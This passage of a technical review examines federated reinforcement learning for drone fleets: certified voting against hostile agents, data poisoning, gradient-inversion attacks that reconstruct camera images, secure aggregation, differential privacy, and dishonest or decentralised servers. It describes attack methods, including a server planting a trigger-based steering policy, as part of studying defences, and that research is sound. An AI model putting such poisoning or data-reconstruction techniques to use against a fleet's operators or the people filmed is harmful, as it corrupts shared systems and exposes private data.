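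Conditions inside the groups favour robust rules, because a hostile majority in a group of six takes four agents, so nine hostile agents can hold a majority in only two groups. But it isn't clear why the same rules failed with nine hostile agents among 30 and held in groups with a similar share. In about four out of five random splits, at least three groups contain two or more hostile agents. One possible reason for the difference is that the attack is designed to change the combined update in each round and doesn't account for the later vote. Attackers who planned for the vote might do more damage.

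Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, reported that ensembles of this kind performed substantially worse in simulated tasks when ten of the 30 agents were compromised, two in each of five groups. This is consistent with the theorem, which certifies protection against at most two compromised agents. But it shows that good results against one set of attacks are weak evidence of protection beyond that limit.

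A certificate can also be much too pessimistic. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that, on handwritten digits, a leading voting method could certify none of its answers when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. Yet the strongest known attack poisoned 3 per cent and lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from over 99 per cent to about 90. The true limit for five groups is probably above two hostile agents, but nobody has shown what it is.

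### More groups, fewer agents in each

To certify a vote against nine hostile agents, the server needs at least 19 groups, and with only 19 the vote has to be unanimous. Splitting 30 agents into 19 groups leaves one or two agents in each. The table shows the trade-off for 30 agents. Its last column estimates how many trajectories each agent has to run compared with an agent that learns alone. The estimate uses only the noise part of FedPG-BR's bound and leaves out constants and hostile agents.

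| Groups | Agents per group | Hostile agents certified, unanimous vote | Trajectories per agent, % of a lone agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
| 7 | 4 or 5 | 3 | 34–40 |
| 15 | 2 | 7 | 63 |
| 19 | 1 or 2 | 9 | 63–100 |

With 19 groups, most of the gain from federation is lost. The robust rules also stop working, because a median or trimmed mean can't identify which of two updates is faulty. Real groups would also be less even than those in the table, because hashing 30 IDs into 19 groups leaves nearly four groups empty on average. The operator would have to balance the groups by some other fixed rule.

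Unanimity is also a strict requirement. If each of 19 policies independently chose the best action in 99 per cent of states, all 19 would agree in only 83 per cent of states. Policies that have learned from one or two agents would probably agree less often.

A larger fleet doesn't help if the share of hostile agents stays the same. To certify a policy against a hostile share α, the server needs more than 2αn groups for n agents, so the average group has fewer than 1/(2α) agents. For α = 0.3, that means fewer than 1.7 agents per group, whatever the size of the fleet. Fang and colleagues also tested 90 agents in nine groups, where 27 agents were hostile and the certificate covered up to four hostile agents.

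The certificate is more useful when a large fleet has a few hostile agents. With ten hostile drones among 1,000, 21 groups of about 48 drones each are enough. Cao and colleagues tested a harder case, in which 100 of the 1,000 participants training a classifier of handwritten digits were hostile. With 500 groups and plain averaging inside each, the vote was correct and certified for 81 per cent of the test images. They also found that using more groups let the system tolerate more hostile participants but lowered its accuracy when there was no attack.

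The trade-off remains when groups overlap. In one version of *FLCert*, each group is a random sample of k participants, so one participant can belong to several groups. Even a unanimous vote is then safe only if fewer than half of all possible groups contain a hostile participant. If nine of 30 participants are hostile, 52 per cent of all possible pairs contain at least one of them, so even groups of two are too large.

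There may be a general reason for this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n clean examples to answer accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The paper proves this only for a few simple classification problems. Applied loosely to the drones, the conjecture suggests that if learning a decent policy takes the experience of six agents, a fleet of 30 can tolerate about five hostile ones, to within a constant factor, and that a better voting scheme would not raise that number much.

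The conjecture also suggests that learning more from less data would help. Wang and colleagues added altered copies of the training images, which doubled the certified robustness of a voting method on one image dataset and tripled it on another without losing accuracy. For drones, starting every group from a policy already trained in a simulator might do the same, but a flaw in that policy could then affect every vote.

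Fang and colleagues found no loss of reward with three, five or seven groups, but their tests were very unlikely to detect one because the tasks are easy, CartPole's reward can't exceed 500, and each agent ran 5,000 trajectories. A better test would be a task in which a single agent rarely meets the important situations, such as the crosswind between towers.

### From one action to a whole flight

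A drone makes thousands of decisions per flight, and each one needs its own certificate. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in offline reinforcement learning, dividing recorded trajectories among as many as 50 policies that then vote on each action. The winning action's lead tends to be small in what the paper calls bottleneck states, where one wrong action does great harm, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in the video game Pong. For a drone, this might be the last second before it reaches a tower. Certificates that hold in 95 per cent of states may therefore be missing in the states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

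One remedy is to count the votes from the last few states as well as the current one, since the right action often stays the same for a while. This improved the certificates in Freeway, a game about crossing a road. In Breakout and a driving task, where good actions change quickly, counting only the current state's votes was often better.

Wu and colleagues also certify the total reward. Their algorithm follows every sequence of actions that a given amount of poisoning could make the vote choose, and takes the lowest total reward it finds. This works only if the environment is deterministic and every run starts from the same state, which excludes drones in wind. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds noise during training to give lower bounds on the expected total reward, including for HalfCheetah. Without any attack, the noise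 lowered the average reward on HalfCheetah from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on its strength. Neither method counts hostile agents, who can corrupt all of their own trajectories at once, and the two theorems for federated voting do not cover total reward.

### Running the policies and choosing the groups

Voting doesn't increase an agent's training work, because each agent still belongs to one group, but it does require more computation when the policies are used. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the computation for one prediction grows in proportion to the number of models, and suggests using smaller models, since each learns from less data. Even 19 copies of a network as small as the one in the remote-controlled cars have only 779,000 parameters in total, which is little for most onboard computers. Running five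 copies of a language model would be a serious computational burden.

A vote can also suppress knowledge that few policies have. If only one drone flies at the harbour, only its group learns about the gusts there, and the other four policies can outvote that group's policy when a drone meets those gusts. Fang and colleagues tested different environments only by adding a little random noise to the agents' rewards, which doesn't create this kind of conflict.

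Whoever assigns agents to groups also has to do so honestly. The certificate already allows for the worst possible placement of hostile agents, but the uncertified protection depends on random assignment to spread them out. An attacker who could choose the groups would need only 12 of 30 agents to hold a majority in three of the five groups of six and win the vote, compared with 16 for a majority in a single group of 30. Cao and colleagues rely on IDs that users can't change after registration, but warn that one powerful computer can simulate many fake devices. Each fake device counts as another hostile agent, so the operator has to control who registers as well as who runs the groups' servers (covered in the section on decentralised designs).

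## What the server can learn about the agents' data

FedPG-BR can remove a faulty update only because the server reads every drone's update separately, including those from honest drones. If updates carry traces of what the cameras recorded, whoever runs the server may be able to learn what is in people's gardens without receiving any images.

### The privacy argument

The argument that federation protects privacy has three premises:

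1. Each agent keeps its own trajectories.
2. Only updates leave the agent.
3. Updates do not reveal the trajectories.

The first claim describes the design. The second is only roughly true, since many systems also send other numbers. The robots in FedDIA report their returns, and the agents in Luo and colleagues' method report how far they are over their safety limits. A delivery firm might not want to send that information to a competitor's server.

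The third premise is false in general, because a drone computes its gradient from its observations. Suppose one unit in the first layer of the policy network receives readings of 0.8 for wind, 0.2 for the distance to the nearest wall and 0.5 for battery charge. The gradient for each of the unit's three weights is the matching reading times a common factor. If the factor is 2, the drone sends 1.6, 0.4 and 1.0. These numbers have the same ratios as the readings, so the server can tell that the wind reading was four times the distance reading.

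If an agent takes one local step, sending its new parameters reveals as much to the server as sending the gradient. The server knows which parameters it broadcast, and the difference between those and the new ones is the gradient times the step size.

When an update combines several observations, their gradients mix and the ratios no longer match any single observation. An attacker can then try gradient inversion, a search for data that would have produced the same gradient. The attacker needs to know the network and the learning rule, and the server usually has both. The studies below assume an honest-but-curious server, which averages correctly but tries to infer private data from what it receives. A server that also alters the policy to extract more data is a stronger threat, covered in the next section.

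### What rewards, dynamics and time add

In image classification, the attacker has to guess a picture and its label. In reinforcement learning, the attacker may also have to guess an action, a reward and the next state, and different combinations can produce the same gradient.

In the earlier Q-learning example, a drone turned at the bridge, received a reward of −1 and reached a state whose best entry was 8.0. With γ = 0.9, the target was 6.2. A reward of 15.2 followed by a state worth −10 would give the same target, as would a reward of 2.6 followed by a state worth 4. The gradient depends on the reward and the next state only through the target, so the server can't use it to distinguish these cases.

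The server can use knowledge of the environment to rule out wrong guesses about an agent's data. No reward in the drone's task exceeds 10, so a guessed reward of 15.2 must be wrong. The state worth 4 might be across the city, too far for the drone to reach in a quarter of a second. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) adds such knowledge to the attack by penalizing guesses with untypical states, impossible rewards or impossible movements. The penalties discourage these guesses but don't exclude them, and the paper's proof gives a looser limit on the error when the true observation is far from the average one. The guarantee on the attack's accuracy is therefore weakest for unusual events, which may be the most private ones.

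Actions are easier to recover than pictures because there are often only a few to choose from. In a policy gradient from a single step, the chosen action's score moves in one direction and all the other scores move in the opposite direction, which distinguishes the chosen action when there are three or more. Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this identifies the action exactly if the action was not already certain under the policy, the outcome differs from the critic's prediction, and any bonus for random behaviour is small.

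Successive observations also resemble each other. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and making four decisions per second moves 2.5 metres between decisions, so its next picture shows most of the same garden. An attacker who has a rough idea of one picture can use it to reconstruct the next more accurately.

### From single pictures to whole trajectories

The three studies of reinforcement learning measure the accuracy of reconstructed pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, PSNR is −10 times the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error. At 20 decibels the typical pixel is wrong by 10 per cent of the brightness range, and at 40 by 1 per cent. A plain grey rectangle scores 10.8 decibels against a picture whose brightness is spread evenly from black to white, so scores near that level may mean the attack recovered nothing.

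Li, Ding and Zhao (2023), in *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, simulated a robot that moves around a home to get a clearer view of an object. It had a colour camera and a depth camera, each with 150 × 150 pixels, and could make seven movements. The attacker received the gradient of one observation at a time. The reconstructed colour pictures had a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.0 decibels for DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, and 17.1 decibels for REINFORCE. Picture quality varied between rooms, with standard deviations above 5 decibels, but the attack identified the action in all 240 samples.

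These conditions favoured the attacker because the gradients came from an untrained network and a single observation. Li and colleagues showed that the leak was possible, but they didn't attack a fleet in training.

He and Anle simulated three agents that sent gradients of their value networks to a server. The agents used an actor-critic algorithm or an offline algorithm called BCQ. The tasks included Atari video games, a car-racing game and simulated walking robots. The attacker already had about 3,000 of the million training samples (0.3 per cent) and could use them to learn which states and movements were typical.

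With the best penalty settings, the attack reconstructed screens from the game Pong with a PSNR of 46.3 and recovered 93 per cent of the actions. For the game Qbert, the figures were 51.3 and 89 per cent. Without the penalty on untypical states, the PSNR was still about 40 in both games. Game screens have large plain areas and the same background in every frame, so these scores cannot be fairly compared with the much lower ones for the household robot.

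The penalties also made the attack more consistent. He and Anle ran it from ten random starting guesses and measured how far apart the results were. They report that the penalties reduced this distance by more than 60 per cent, but the reductions in their figures are 62 per cent in Breakout, 55 in Seaquest and 19 for a four-legged robot. An attacker who estimated the typical state from only 500 samples got worse reconstructions than one with no estimate.

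Bhujel and colleagues went on to reconstruct whole sequences. Their simulated robot had to navigate to a point in a home using 84 × 84 pixel colour images. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn left or right, or tilt its camera up or down. The robot learned with PPO or A2C, two common actor-critic algorithms, and sent the server one gradient for every time step, in order.

The attacker first trained a model on pictures and gradients from 108 simulated scenes, which took 11 to 13 hours on six data-centre processors. The model then reconstructed trajectories from 12 new scenes, at 3 to 4.5 milliseconds per picture. The mean PSNR was 18.8 with PPO and 18.9 with A2C, and the attack recovered every action. After further training on a tenth of the trajectories from the new scenes, the PSNR for PPO rose to 20.9.

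Bhujel and colleagues varied the sequence length to measure how much the sequence contributed. With PPO, a smaller version of their model scored 12.9 decibels on single gradients, 18.7 on sequences of eight and 20.3 on sequences of 64. The best single-picture attack, an older method that treats each gradient separately, scored 16.8. Sequences of eight therefore improved on that attack by about 2 decibels, compared with about 6 over the smaller model's own score on single gradients. With A2C, sequences longer than eight did not improve the score further.

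The attack can expose the layout of a room and the robot's route through it, but it probably couldn't read a letter on the table. The typical pixel is wrong by 11 per cent of the brightness range at 18.8 decibels. Even a picture with a higher score can lose small objects. In a picture this small, a white object of 5 × 5 pixels could vanish from a black background and the score would still be 24.5 decibels. Bhujel and colleagues' conclusion that receiving a robot's gradients is nearly equivalent to receiving its raw sensor data is therefore too strong. The result also depended on the robot's network. With a small transformer, the pictures scored only 14.0 decibels, although the attack still recovered 99 per cent of the actions.

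### Whether larger updates protect

The main results in all three studies come from gradients computed from a single observation or time step. A drone that makes four decisions per second and sends an update after two hours of deliveries averages its gradient across 28,800 steps, which should make the attacker's task much harder.

He and Anle tested batches of up to ten samples. In Pong, the mean squared error rose from 0.000008 for one sample to 0.00027 for three and 0.044 for ten, and batches larger than three often produced only noise. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state is a short list of numbers instead of a picture, the error was still below 0.0003 with ten samples. Averaging may therefore protect a drone's camera pictures better than its position and speed.

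Bhujel and colleagues averaged groups of consecutive gradients and tried to reconstruct the last picture in each group. Their best PSNR was 18.0 for groups of four and 16.0 for groups of eight. The attack could no longer match actions to steps, but it could estimate how often the robot had taken each action. Compared with assuming that all five actions were equally common, its error was 31 per cent lower for groups of four and 12 per cent lower for groups of eight. Consecutive pictures look alike, so their average still resembles one picture. Mixing steps from forty separate flights would probably hide more.

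All the gradients in each group came from the same policy parameters. When an agent takes several local steps, its parameters change after each one, and the server receives only the total change. None of the three studies tested this case, so the best evidence comes from ordinary federated learning.

Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, attacked participants who were training a classifier of handwritten characters. Each participant made ten passes through ten batches of five images, then sent its new parameters. After these 100 local steps, the attack still recovered more than 45 per cent of the images on average, compared with less than 10 per cent for an earlier method. It relied partly on simulating the participant's training and partly on the fact that every pass used the same images.

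Local steps alone therefore don't reliably protect the data. PPO also trains on the same trajectories several times, which may give an attacker a similar advantage. An algorithm that collects new flights after every step doesn't reuse its data this way, and the later flights come from policies that the server never receives. But these experiments on 50 small images don't establish how much a server could recover from an update based on 28,800 steps of flight.

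### Showing the server only the sum

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their mean. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum while hiding the individual updates. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues.

Suppose three drones want to send 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for one parameter. Each pair of drones first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. The first and second drones agree on 7, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 4. They then send:

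- first drone: 0.4 + 7 + 2 = 9.4
- second drone: 0.2 − 7 + 4 = −2.8
- third drone: 0.3 − 2 − 4 = −5.7

The masked numbers add up to 0.9, the same as the true values, because every secret number is added once and subtracted once. The server divides by three and gets the correct mean of 0.3. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each masked number is equally likely to take any value and reveals nothing by itself.

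The method requires extra messages and makes the fleet depend on every drone finishing the round. If the third drone loses its connection after the pairs have agreed on their numbers, the server's sum is 9.4 − 2.8 = 6.6 instead of 0.6. The drones can give one another pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining drones can help remove the leftover masks. If every pair shares a secret, five drones need ten secrets and a thousand drones need 499,500. Secure aggregation also doesn't suit an asynchronous server, because there is no sum to hide an update in.

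Secure aggregation also does not hide the sum of the updates. If the second and third drones share their updates with the server, it can subtract them from the sum to get the first drone's. Dimitrov and colleagues describe attacks on sums from many participants as an unsolved problem, but warn that even sums do not give absolute privacy. Bhujel and colleagues did not test secure aggregation because it requires heavy cryptography and additional assumptions. These drawbacks matter more for a robot that reports every time step than for a drone that reports every two hours.

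Homomorphic encryption serves the same purpose but takes extra computing time. He and Anle tried a simplified version. In their main text, they list it among defences that fall short of perfect protection, but in their appendix they report that it prevented reconstruction without lowering the return, and the figures support the appendix.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from the result of a computation. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S,

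P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without the record. With ε = 1, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length and then adds random noise. The length limit prevents any single record from changing the result much. The privacy guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, unlike a defence designed against a known attack.

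For a drone, the privacy guarantee depends heavily on what counts as one record. If a record is one time step, the guarantee covers a single picture, but the pictures just before and after it show the same garden. Under the simplest accounting rule, ε values add up, so eight steps with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 8. Hiding a whole flight requires limiting the flight's total influence. Bhujel and colleagues also call for protecting whole sequences rather than each gradient separately.

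Shortening the gradients can also remove what the fleet most needs to learn. In the earlier example, 39 ordinary flights each contributed 1 to a drone's gradient and a crash contributed −40, so the average was about 0. If the method limits each contribution to a size of 5, the average becomes (39 − 5)/40 = 0.85, and the crash has little effect on the update.

He and Anle measured how the noise affected both the policy's return and the attack. For Hopper, with a noise variance of 0.00001, the return was 95.5 and the attack recovered 81 per cent of the actions. At 0.001, the return was 73.5 and the attack still recovered 63 per cent. At 0.01, recovery fell to 10 per cent, but the return was only 35. They state no value of ε, so the results don't show how much return a given privacy guarantee would lose. They had only three agents. Averaging reduces independent noise, so a large fleet could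 use the same noise and lose less return.

### Sending fewer or coarser numbers

Pruning keeps only the largest numbers in a gradient and sets the rest to zero. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels (256 with eight bits, 16 with four and 4 with two). Engineers use both to save bandwidth, and it would be useful if they also protected privacy.

Bhujel and colleagues tested them along with noise and DP-SGD. The table gives their results for PPO. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, and is 1 when they are identical. Random guessing among five actions would be right 20 per cent of the time.

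| Defence | Structural similarity | Actions recovered, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 99.9 |
| Pruning, keeping 10% of the gradient | 0.62 | 99.9 |
| Quantisation, 8 bits | 0.62 | 99.9 |
| Quantisation, 4 bits | 0.42 | 37.9 |
| Quantisation, 2 bits | 0.38 | 19.4 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.60 | 94.9 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.44 | 59.9 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 0.35 | 21.4 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 0.35 | 17.6 |

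DP-SGD gave the strongest protection, and quantisation to two or four bits also helped. Pruning did almost nothing, which is less surprising given the size of the gradient. The robot's gradient has 936,102 numbers, so a tenth of it is still more than four times the 21,168 numbers in one colour picture.

The coarse rounding that protects the data can also reduce the return, an effect Bhujel and colleagues did not measure. In He and Anle's tests with Hopper, the return was 93.7 with encryption, which leaves the gradient's values unchanged, but 70.3 with eight-bit rounding and 34.6 with four-bit rounding. The two studies used different algorithms, so their results can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that eight-bit rounding can reduce the return without adding much privacy.

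The defences are probably weaker than the table suggests, because the attacker had trained only on undefended gradients. When Bhujel and colleagues averaged groups of four gradients in the same study, the original attack estimated the robot's mix of actions less accurately than a guess of equal shares for every action. After training on averaged gradients, the attack was clearly more accurate than that guess. An attacker who trained on four-bit gradients might likewise recover more than 38 per cent of the actions.

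The same doubt applies to the results for DP-SGD at ε = 10, where the mathematical guarantee is very weak. The attack did about as badly there as at ε = 1, perhaps because the shortened, noisy gradients were unlike anything in its training data. The test can't show whether ε = 10 would stop an attacker who had trained the attack on such gradients.

### Filtering what the server cannot read

The filters against hostile agents need to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides them. In the example with three drones, the median of the true values is 0.3, but the median of the masked values is −2.8, which is meaningless. If one drone sends a huge false value, the server gets a bad sum and can't identify which drone caused it.

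The updates can still be weighted by how much data each drone has, since each drone can multiply its update by the weight before masking it. But the server then has to rely on the drone to use the right weight.

An operator can combine the two safeguards by using secure aggregation within small groups and then filtering the groups' results. Suppose 30 drones form ten groups of three, and the server takes the median of the ten group means. The server never receives a single drone's update, but one hostile drone can spoil its group's mean. The median is reliable only if most groups contain no hostile drone, so in the worst case it can tolerate only four hostile drones, compared with 14 if the server could see all 30 updates. Privacy is also weaker than with one sum over all 30 drones, because each update is hidden among only three.

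The voting method of Fang and colleagues could use secure aggregation within each group and still keep its certificate. But each group would have to use a plain average, so the fleet would lose much of the extra protection that robust rules gave in the experiments.

The server can also use cryptography to check an update without seeing it. A drone can attach a proof that every number in its update lies within a fixed range, though this takes extra computation. In the earlier example, four honest drones sent updates that added up to 4.3. If the limit is ±1.5, a hostile fifth drone can pull the mean from 1.075 down to 0.56, but not to −10. The check blocks extreme values but not false updates of ordinary size. To detect those as well, two servers could each hold half of every masked update and jointly compute the distances between updates. This takes many more messages, and privacy is lost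 if the two servers share what they hold.

With differential privacy, each drone can add noise to its own update before sending it, so the server's filter can still compare individual updates. But the noise pushes honest updates apart. In a network of 41,000 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 per parameter puts two otherwise identical updates about 2.9 apart. That is about four times the narrow threshold of 0.69 in one FedPG-BR experiment. The server would have to widen the threshold, which would let more faulty updates through.

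How much privacy protection a fleet needs depends on who owns it. If one firm owns the server and all five drones, it already has access to the pictures, so it can let the server read every update and use the strongest filter. Five competing firms have reason to distrust the server and one another, but with only five drones they can't form groups large enough to hide an update and still outvote a hostile member.

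## Doing without a trusted server

Five competing firms that train one policy together need someone to run the server. The operator has more power than any hostile drone, because a hostile drone controls only one of the five updates, while the operator controls the policy that all five drones fly.

### What a dishonest server can do

An attacker who takes over a single server can write anything into the final model, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) point out in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*. The attacker could, for example, broadcast a policy that flies normally until a certain sign comes into view and then steers into it.

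The server can also ignore updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way a server might deviate, along with reweighting updates, replacing them and altering the scores that decide which ones a filter accepts. If the firm that runs the server wants to keep a rival out of the harbour, it can drop the rival's harbour update in every round. The rival would notice only that the shared policy flies badly there, which an honest distance filter can also cause. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that a server might skip part of the calculation to save resources or sell the finished model without the participants' consent.

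Robust aggregation gives no protection against an untrustworthy server, because the server itself runs the filter. Fan and colleagues explicitly assume a trustworthy server, and newer methods still depend on one. For example, *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) reduces the number of communication rounds to nearly a constant, but every exchange still goes through a central server.

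A server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different policies to different drones. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) concludes that secure aggregation, as federated learning has used it, adds no security against such a server. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a simple version of the attack. The server chooses policies for two drones so that their updates cancel, say 0.5 and −0.5, and sends the third drone an ordinary policy. The masks cancel as usual, so if the third drone's update is 0.3, the sum is also 0.3. The server now has that drone's update and can try to reconstruct its pictures.

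The defence adds almost no overhead. Each pair of drones shares a secret, and each drone computes the pair's mask from that secret and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the policy it received. If the policies differ, so do the masks. One drone may add 7 while the other subtracts 5, and the leftover 2 makes the sum useless to the server. The server must therefore send every drone the same policy to get a usable sum, but that policy can still be a bad one.

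### Checking the server's arithmetic

Agents can check the server's sum without seeing one another's updates. Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, do this for ordinary federated learning with one extra number per agent. For example, three drones have the updates (0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.1), which sum to (0.9, 0.3). After the server returns its result, all three drones generate the same random vector, say (3, 5). Each multiplies its own update by this vector, number by number, and adds the products. They get 1.7, 2.1 and 0.4, which total 4.2. The correct sum also gives 2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2 and passes. A false result of (0.9, 0.8) gives 6.7 and fails.

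A server that had the vector in advance could cheat, because (5.9, −2.7) also gives 4.2. The drones therefore generate the vector from a hash of the server's result, so any change to the result also changes the vector. Earlier methods had to keep such a vector secret from the server. EIFL also encrypts what the server handles, and the agents do the last step of the sum themselves, so the server never gets the finished model. The check works only if no agent helps the server by sending a false number. It also covers only sums, so a server that computes a median or applies a filter could still cheat.

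Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a way for a server to filter agents' updates and prove that it did so correctly. Each agent publishes a commitment to its update, which hides the numbers but prevents anyone from changing them later. The server compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates, drops those whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these steps, which others can check without seeing the updates. In tests with poisoned updates, the average loss of accuracy was below 4 per cent, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The researchers avoided the median because it requires sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove.

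This scheme offers no privacy from the server, which still reads every update. It would also cover only part of FedPG-BR or ByzPG, because in both the server adds trajectories of its own. A proof could confirm the arithmetic on those trajectories, but not that the server actually collected them.

### Agents that aggregate for themselves

Jordan and colleagues remove the server altogether. In their method, DecByzPG, every drone keeps its own copy of the policy and does the server's work itself. All copies start from the same parameters, and each iteration has five steps:

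1. The drones decide whether to collect a large batch of trajectories or a small one. They all run the same random number generator, started from the common initial parameters, so they all get the same answer.
2. Each drone flies with its own policy and estimates the gradient. After a small batch, it corrects the direction in which it last moved instead of estimating a new one from nothing.
3. Each drone sends its estimate to all the others and combines the estimates it receives using a robust rule, such as a version of the geometric median.
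4. Each drone changes its parameters accordingly.
5. The drones send one another their new parameters and run an agreement protocol.

The last step is necessary because a hostile drone can send one estimate to the harbour drone and another to the suburban drone. Without it, the honest drones would end the iteration with different policies, and their policies would diverge further in the next.

In a fleet of five with one hostile drone, each honest drone adopts the mean of the four sets of parameters that lie closest together. Suppose one parameter is 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 at the four honest drones, and the hostile drone reports 1.0 to two of them and 1.4 to the other two. The first pair averages 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and moves to 1.075. The other pair averages 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 and moves to 1.275. The pairs still disagree, but the gap between the highest and lowest honest values has shrunk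 from 0.4 to 0.2. The protocol guarantees that each repetition at least halves this gap, so ten repetitions would bring it below 0.0004.

DecByzPG tolerates Byzantine agents as long as they make up less than a quarter of the fleet, compared with less than half for ByzPG. Finding the closest set also takes too long in a large fleet. With 100 agents, 24 of them Byzantine, there are more than 10²² possible sets of 76. In a faster version, each agent averages the parameters nearest to its own, but the Byzantine share must be below one fifth, so a fleet of five drones could not tolerate even one hostile drone.

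Like ByzPG, the method assumes identical environments and reliable messages between honest agents. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks on the links between agents, which Jordan and colleagues rule out. The method also assumes that an agent that stops being Byzantine still has the right parameters. A drone with a flipped bit in its stored policy would break this assumption when it started to behave honestly again. In a large fleet, the guarantee may also not cover a few honest agents whose parameters are far from the rest.

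### What the method costs

To bring the gradient down to length ε, each of K agents needs a number of trajectories of order

α^(3/2)/ε⁴ + √α/(Kε⁴) + √α/(√K·ε³) + 1/(Kε³),

where α is again the Byzantine share. The last two terms are the same as for ByzPG with its trusted server, so the first two are the price of doing without one. If all agents are honest, only the last term remains and the speed-up is linear.

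The first term doesn't shrink as agents join. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, a lone honest agent needs 1,000 trajectories. Ten agents, two of them Byzantine, need about 240 each with a trusted server and about 1,580 each without one. Without a trusted server, a hundred agents with 20 Byzantine ones would still need about 990 each, so by this bound an honest agent gains almost nothing from joining when a fifth of the agents are Byzantine. With only one Byzantine agent among the hundred, the figure falls to 40.

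The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG on CartPole and LunarLander with 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, the most that the theorem allows. The Byzantine agents acted at random, sent large random numbers, or chose gradients that cancelled the honest ones. DecByzPG learned almost as well as 13 honest agents that used plain averaging, and in every test it learned faster than an honest agent learning alone. Plain averaging withstood random actions in CartPole but not in LunarLander.

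These results are averages over ten runs of two easy simulated tasks. As described, none of the attacks deliberately sends conflicting values to different agents, which is what the agreement protocol is meant to counter. The experiments therefore test the robust rule more than the agreement protocol.

Communication is the larger practical drawback. With a server, a round takes 2n messages, one to and one from each agent. If every agent writes to every other instead, a single exchange takes n(n − 1) messages, or about n². That is 20 messages instead of 10 for five drones, and 9,900 instead of 200 for a hundred. DecByzPG needs one such exchange for the gradients and κ more for the agreement, so it sends (1 + κ)n(n − 1) messages in total. The number κ grows only with the logarithm of the fleet size and of the required accuracy.

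With κ = 10 and a policy of 41,000 parameters at four bytes each, each drone in a fleet of 13 would upload about 22 megabytes per iteration, compared with 0.16 megabytes if there were a server. ByzPG also requires nothing from its agents in most steps, while DecByzPG's agents exchange all these messages in every step.

### Several servers, or a program that travels

Another way to avoid relying on one machine is to run several servers. El Mhamdi and colleagues built such a system, LiuBei, for ordinary supervised learning. Each server collects the updates from all agents, applies a robust rule and changes its own copy of the model. To tolerate f hostile servers, the system needs at least 3f + 1 servers in total, so it needs at least four to tolerate one.

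An agent requests the new model from only one server and runs two checks on it. It uses its own gradient to estimate the next model, and rejects a model too far from this estimate. It also computes the ratio of the change in its gradient to the change in parameters, and compares this ratio with those from earlier rounds. If the model fails a check, the agent tries the next server. The servers periodically exchange their copies of the model so that the honest servers' copies stay similar. Three servers would be enough to tolerate one hostile server if every agent requested the model from all three every time.

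LiuBei lost about 5 per cent in accuracy compared with an unprotected system and had a convergence overhead of around 24 per cent. El Mhamdi and colleagues considered standard replication, in which the copies agree on every step, but this requires several rounds of messages per update and several workers with the same data. Two drones could hardly have the same data, since no two flights are alike.

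LiuBei's checks assume that all agents have the same kind of data. The drones don't, so the harbour drone might reject honest policies because its own gradient points in a different direction. The servers also have to fail independently. If four servers share an administrator's password, one attacker can take over all of them, whereas five firms that each run a server can tolerate one dishonest firm. Independence also matters for the separately trained groups that vote on each action, since a dishonest server spoils only its own group's vote unless it runs all the groups.

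*On Decentralizing Federated Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Robot Scenarios* (Nair, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) replaces the server with a program that travels from robot to robot. Its five simulated robots learned to avoid obstacles in arenas with zero to four blocks. After 500 learning steps, or about 32 seconds, the program copied the first robot's Q-table, carried it to the second robot, merged the two tables and moved on. From the fifth robot it went back along the same route and gave each robot the merged table.

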